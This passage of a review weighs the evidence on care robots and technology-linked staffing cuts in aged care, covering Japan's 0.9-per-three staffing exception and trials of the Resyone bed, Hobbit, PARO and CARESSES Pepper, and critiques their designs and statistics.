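The next change affected daytime staffing too. According to a government briefing from December 2023, it began in December 2021, when the care company SOMPO Care proposed operating with fewer staff than the standard of one full-time-equivalent carer or nurse for every three residents who need care. The proposal led to the exception described earlier, under which certain homes have needed only 0.9 full-time-equivalent staff for every three such residents since 2024. The exception covers a category that includes fee-charging homes and serviced housing, while ordinary nursing homes remain under the old ratio. The briefing also mentions a plan to extend the exception to other homes if national trials succeed.

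For a home with 60 residents, the required staff would fall from 20 full-time equivalents to 18. Assuming a 40-hour week, that removes 80 hours of staff time a week, or about 11 minutes per resident per day. The technology and any reorganisation of tasks would have to save at least that much time to avoid making the remaining staff busier. Wearable lifting aids would be unlikely to save that much, because they reduce strain, not the time tasks take.

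The rules contain real safeguards. MHLW's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, the draft text of the exception, requires a trial of at least three months. A committee that includes the staff who provide the care must confirm that quality has held up and that the burden on staff is lighter. The home can then reduce staffing only as far as the trial results support. A ministry summary adds five safety conditions:

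- Staff must have enough rest breaks and fair working conditions.
- The home must have people, mainly staff who live nearby, to call in during an emergency.
- It must check the equipment regularly for faults.
- It must train staff.
- Staff must still visit residents who individually need a visit.

The trial has a serious limitation, because the home has to keep to the normal standard of one carer to three residents throughout. The trial can show that staff have time to spare at that ratio, but not how residents or staff will fare with 0.9 carers to three residents, the level the home is asking to use.

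The national trials had a broader design. The ministry's April 2023 outline covered night monitoring, care robots, assistants who take over simple tasks, and ideas proposed by care companies. The ministry planned to measure how staff spent their time, their breaks, anxiety and motivation, and residents' abilities and cognition. These measures were better than those used in most of the studies in the 69-study review. In a May 2025 plan, the ministry judged two kinds of change effective, neither of which involves a machine that lifts people or talks to them: using monitors to decide when to visit residents at night, and using software to avoid copying out records.

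Eggleston and colleagues' results offer limited reassurance about the new rules. Their data come from 2017, before either change, and from non-profit nursing homes, which the daytime exception doesn't cover. The average custodial home in their sample had one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, well above the legal minimum. The true margin is narrower, because they counted people rather than the full-time equivalents used in the law. Even so, a lower minimum would make no immediate difference to many such homes, and would matter most to homes that already employ as few people as the law allows.

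Residents may be worse off with fewer staff even if the sensors work. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, an analysis of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes surveyed in 2020, 2022 and 2024, found fewer pressure ulcers in homes with more full-time equivalent care staff per resident, but no link between staffing and restraint use. Lee and colleagues found fewer pressure ulcers in homes with more robots, but those homes also tended to have more staff. Neither study can show what happens when a home adds sensors while cutting staff.

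The Japanese government's measure of productivity in care could encourage staffing cuts. Its Digital Agency publishes the staffing ratio as an indicator of productivity gains. A home would improve on that indicator if it used its sensors to run with fewer carers, but not if it kept all its carers and gave each resident another 11 minutes of company a day.

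## What field studies found about safety, independence and dignity

Studies of care recipients have usually measured their mood. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials and pooled results on seven outcomes: psychiatric symptoms, quality of life, depression, agitation, stress and pain, social skills, and cognitive function. They did not pool results on falls, independence or dignity. Evidence on these comes mostly from small studies with no comparison group and from surveys of care homes.

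### A bed that turns into a wheelchair

Half of the Resyone bed separates at the press of a switch and becomes an electric wheelchair, so a carer only has to move the resident sideways onto that half. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2022) studied three residents of a Japanese nursing home who had dementia and were almost bedridden. Each needed two or three carers for a transfer without Resyone, but only one with it.

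For two weeks, staff recorded where each resident went. The researchers then proposed a new outing for each resident, and staff kept recording for another four weeks. The table shows the two weeks before the change and each half of the four weeks after it.

| Resident | New outing | Share of visits that went there | All visits | Visits with a positive facial expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, early 80s | Entrance and garden | 0% → 10% → 12% | 47 → 58 → 45 | 7% → 18% → 13% |
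| Woman, late 70s | Entrance, to see the garden | 0% → 7% → 16% | 55 → 56 → 27 | 8% → 23% → 39% |
| Woman, late 80s | Corridor, to look outside | 19% → 65% → 79% | 36 → 42 → 27 | 3% → 0% → 20% |

The residents went to more places but didn't go out more often. In the last fortnight, the man made about five visits to the entrance or garden, and the younger woman made about four to the entrance. Her total fell partly because she was unwell for at least three days.

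Two of the three had been using Resyone for five and eight months when the study began. Until then, they had regularly gone only to the dining room, the hall and the bathroom. The bed had made other trips possible for months, but nobody made them routine until the researchers suggested it. Resyone still mattered, because a carer on an outing can't predict when the resident will want to go back, and if getting back into bed took three people, two others would have to be free then.

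The results on facial expressions are weaker. The carers who rated the residents' faces also took part in the outings and knew what the researchers hoped to find. Kato and colleagues argue that individual bias was unlikely because about 30 carers did the rating, but using many raters wouldn't remove a bias they all shared. One resident reportedly spoke for the first time during an outing and continued to speak afterwards. Two residents also met relatives at the entrance, where the home allowed visits through a glass screen during the pandemic.

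The residents still needed a carer for every trip, so they did not gain independence in the ACCOMPANY project's sense. Researchers and staff chose the destinations, and the study doesn't show that the residents gained any control over where they went. They did gain company and a view of the garden, which are good reasons to use the bed.

### Three weeks at home with Hobbit

Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm and a touchscreen, was meant to help older people manage alone. It could pick objects up off the floor, give reminders, lead exercises and call for help after a fall. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Vienna, reports on trials in 18 homes in Austria, Greece and Sweden in 2015. The participants, who were at least 75 and lived alone, kept the robot for three weeks and used it however they liked.

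The team removed carpets, cables and sometimes mirrors, and excluded homes with stairs or free-roaming pets. Even so, the robot often failed. The table shows how well some of its functions worked over its 268 days of use.

| Function | Days it worked | Days it partly worked | Days it didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on command | 208 | 39 | 21 |
| Coming when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Going to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
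| Emergency help | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Following the person | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Giving reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

The thesis gives higher success rates, such as 20% to 23% for picking up objects, because it counts each day of partial success as half a day. If only days of full success are counted, picking up objects worked on 5% of days. This function was supposed to prevent falls by keeping the floor clear, so its failure affected safety as well as convenience.

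Most participants saw Hobbit more as a toy than as something that would help them stay at home. None felt it had helped them with anything they would have struggled to do alone, though some exercised more and others said it kept them busy. Bajones also measured self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can cope, in 16 of the participants. Nine scored lower on the last day than before the trial and four scored higher. The change wasn't statistically significant, and there was no comparison group without the robot.

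Hobbit also interfered with people's control over small things. It sometimes drove off to charge while someone was still playing a game on its screen. When it left its charging station without saying why, people who didn't understand the reason cancelled the task, even if it was meant to help them. Bajones recommends that a robot state its reason whenever it starts something by itself. This would also help the person decide whether to stop it.

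### False alarms, falls and restraint

Hobbit made 555 emergency calls by itself during the trials, about two per day of use, and none was for a real emergency. Its fall detector made mistakes, and it misread exercise movements as a gesture for help.

Louis falls about once a week. A robot that detected every fall but gave false alarms at this rate would make about 14 false calls for every real one. For someone who fell once a year, the ratio would be about 750 to one. Louis's relatives would probably stop taking the calls seriously. Letting Louis delay an alert but not cancel it, as the focus groups suggested, would only make the false alarms arrive later. With an alarm this unreliable, a conscious person needs a way to say that nothing has happened.

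Nobody had an emergency during the trials, so they can't show how many real falls Hobbit would have missed. Participants said the robot didn't make them feel safer. One pointed out that someone lying on the floor might not be able to reach its emergency button. Scores for fear of falling didn't change significantly, though seven of the 16 people were more worried a week after the trial than before it, and three were less worried.

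Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend measuring false alarms per day and how long a system takes to recover from a fault. They warn that staff may disable even a technically capable system if its alerts add to their work.

The most relevant evidence on monitoring in care homes comes from Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, who found that robots were associated with less use of restraints. The link is plausible because staff who are alerted as soon as a resident gets up have less reason to keep them in bed with a belt or rails. If the sensors caused the reduction, residents gained freedom without staff giving up on safety. But sensors can also restrict residents if a carer puts them back to bed every time they sit up, and a count of belts and rails would not include that.

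The reported link between mobility robots and more falls is harder to interpret. The robots may have been unsafe, or the homes that bought them may have had frailer residents. Residents may instead have walked more, which would have given them more chances to fall, and some might accept that risk in order to walk more. Researchers would need to count falls per hour of walking as well as per resident to tell these explanations apart.

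The evidence on night checks is weaker still. Many Japanese services with monitoring devices have stopped making fixed rounds, but that doesn't show whether residents slept better or got help sooner. None of these findings comes from a trial that gave sensors to some homes and not others.

### A robot seal, switched on and off

The evidence on mood is much stronger, largely because of a trial of PARO, the robotic seal. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes so that residents wouldn't come across another group's seal. Nine homes used PARO, ten used the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued usual care.

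Residents with a seal spent 15 minutes alone with it on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. A research assistant asked for their assent each time, brought the seal and left. Other researchers analysed videos of the residents. The table gives the differences between groups after ten weeks as effect sizes, which are relative to how much individuals vary. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

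| Outcome | PARO or the switched-off seal | PARO or usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more with PARO | Not applicable |
| Talking | 0.29 more with PARO | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 more with PARO |
| Agitation seen on video | No significant difference | 0.12 less with PARO |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

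PARO's robotic features made residents look at the seal more and talk more, but did not make them measurably calmer or happier than a soft toy did. In the first week, PARO gave clearly more pleasure than the toy (an effect of 0.59), but by week five the difference was no longer significant. Five weeks after the sessions ended, PARO had no remaining benefit. The staff ratings of agitation are less reliable than the videos because many staff didn't complete the forms.

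PARO may also have had a harmful effect. In weeks one and five, residents with PARO showed slightly more anger than those receiving usual care. In the videos, a small group of people appeared to become angry, for example when an activity was interrupted, other residents handled the seal, or someone took it away. A home could avoid some of this without changing the robot by letting residents decide when a session starts and ends.

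Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be a good choice when money is short, and that PARO should not replace time with staff. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* tests robot cats and dogs as cheaper alternatives to PARO, which it says costs about £5,000. In Kim and Jeon's analysis, this four-month trial had the largest effect size for psychiatric symptoms, at 1.05.

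Kim and Jeon's pooled results are less encouraging. Across six trials, care robots reduced psychiatric symptoms by 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84), but leaving out any one of five of those trials made the reduction statistically non-significant. The average effects on agitation (0.32), depression (0.20) and quality of life (0.15) could all be due to chance, and some of the depression data came from children. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine clinical use.

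Some residents may benefit from PARO much more than average. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia, describes an analysis in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from the robot. If that is right, PARO helps least with the residents whom staff find hardest to calm.

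Another review, *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, found two studies in which PARO reduced the need for drugs to treat symptoms such as anxiety. That would matter more than a few minutes of pleasure, because such drugs can leave people drowsy and unsteady. The effect should be tested in a larger trial that compares PARO with the switched-off seal.

### Being watched, deceived or treated as a child

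Field trials have recorded people's reactions to robots more often than their opinions of them. Video can show that a woman smiled at PARO, but not whether she thought it was alive or would mind finding out that it wasn't.

If the switched-off seal improves mood about as much as the working one, a home can offer the comfort with less pretence. But a family that objects to the robot because it deceives their mother may also object to a cuddly toy because it makes her look like a child. The trial can't settle whether the seal is appropriate, and the answer may differ between two residents who enjoy it equally.

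Hobbit's users had no serious cognitive impairment, and their answers suggest that people can enjoy a pretence without believing it. Before the trial, they expected the robot to be something like a friend or pet. Midway through, they mostly didn't see it that way, and most stressed that it was a machine. But one participant said, "I want to see him as something that is alive." They liked hearing the robot use their names, but most saw no point in its offers to return favours, and some found them annoying.

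Evidence on being watched is just as limited. In the CARESSES trial, described below, residents knew that researchers were watching and listening for safety reasons, and the researchers think this may have inhibited their conversations with the robot. Of the residents who did not take part, 14 said they were too tired, three opposed robots in care homes, and three had relatives who refused consent. All of them had passed a check of their cognitive abilities, so it isn't clear why relatives were involved in the decision.

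Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues expect these conflicts to be common. Clinicians may want detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and families may want human contact while staff prefer automation that saves time. Trials that measure only mood will not detect these conflicts.

### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes Brian and Brenda Marquis of New Hampshire, who couldn't find enough home care workers. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and Brenda looks after him from a motorised wheelchair. Their robot, a wheeled Stretch 4 they call Robbie, comes out of the hallway several times a day. It reminds Brian to eat lunch or drink water, and it asks whether he wants to exercise before it starts a video.

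The robot gives Brian a chance to refuse and takes over some of the prompting that Brenda would otherwise do. But the report contains no measurements, so it can't show how much longer the couple will be able to stay at home, or whether they could have managed without the robot. Both are 59, younger than most people in this field's studies, and a university laboratory runs the project, giving them support that few households have.

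The other recent deployments covered earlier provide little more evidence. The evidence on the social robots that Euronews described in German care homes and on the mobile shower in Wuzhen is also anecdotal, and the Japanese survey of transfer devices recorded managers' impressions. The SkyWalker trial measured results, but in only six patients.

### A robot that adapted to its user

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing in care homes whether a robot should adjust to the person using it. It compared two versions of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, with care without a robot.

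One version started with information about the resident's culture, which could be English, Indian or Japanese. With an English resident, it might wave and then talk about football or Hollywood films. In the second week, it adjusted to what the resident had told it. It also applied what it learned to related topics, so if an English resident said he liked sumo wrestling, it would infer that he might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

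The other version didn't have this information and made more general guesses. It might bow to the same resident and ask whether he liked Bollywood films. In the second week, it also remembered his answers and adjusted to them, but didn't use them to guess about related topics.

#### Who took part and what changed

*The CARESSES study protocol* set a target of 45 residents. The trial was completed by 33, in eight homes in England and one in Japan. Their average age was 82. Fifteen identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. The trial excluded people with severe dementia or severe frailty. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could talk to it, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives.

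The table shows average scores before and after the trial, except in the last row, which compares residents' opinions of the robot after one week and after two.

| Measure | Culture-specific robot (12 people) | General robot (11 people) | No robot (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Overall mental health (0 to 100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
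| Loneliness (8 to 32, higher is worse) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence (0 to 28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | Not applicable |

Emotional wellbeing changed significantly more favourably with the culture-specific robot than with no robot (p = 0.019). The difference was also significant when the researchers combined the two robot groups (p = 0.031). Loneliness and physical health didn't change significantly.

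Most of the gap in wellbeing arose because scores fell by 15 points among people without a robot, while they rose by six points among those with the culture-specific one. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been disappointed to see others get a robot. If so, the trial partly measured the effect of being left out. Wellbeing was also the only one of 12 outcomes that differed significantly between people with the culture-specific robot and people with no robot, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

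#### Whether adapting made the difference

The trial doesn't show that the culture-specific robot was better than the general one. Users of the culture-specific robot did better on overall mental health, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The p-value was either 0.054 or 0.065 (the article's text and table give different values), and both are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Loneliness fell slightly more among users of the general robot.

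Papadopoulos and colleagues also write that ratings of cultural competence improved more for the culture-specific robot, but in their own totals, ratings rose by 1.6 points for that robot and 1.8 for the general one. This tiny difference does not support the idea that knowing someone's culture helped the robot learn about them faster. The groups, of 12 and 11 people, were too small to show whether it did. A trial would need about 64 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

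Even a much larger trial of this design couldn't show whether adapting helps, because both robots adapted in the second week, each in a different way, and no robot stayed the same for comparison. The robots also adapted their greetings and topics of conversation, not how they balanced values such as privacy and safety. A wrong guess about whether to report a fall could do a resident far more harm than a wrong guess about Bollywood films.

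About 11 days into the Hobbit trials, the team switched every robot from a machine-like manner to a more companionable one. The switch made no difference to people's attitudes or sense of attachment, and nobody noticed that the robot was supposed to seek them out more often. But everyone had the two modes in the same order, and the robots' constant failures may have hidden any effect.

No field trial appears to have compared a care robot that adjusts its value trade-offs during use with the same robot on fixed settings. Kim and Jeon's review wasn't designed to find one, since it looked for trials that compared robots with usual care, other activities, switched-off robots or a waiting list. A fairly simple trial could let half the participants choose whom a fall alarm calls and how long it waits before calling, and give the other half a sensible default. Researchers would record the number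 of false alarms, how long people spent on the floor, and how many people switched the robot off.
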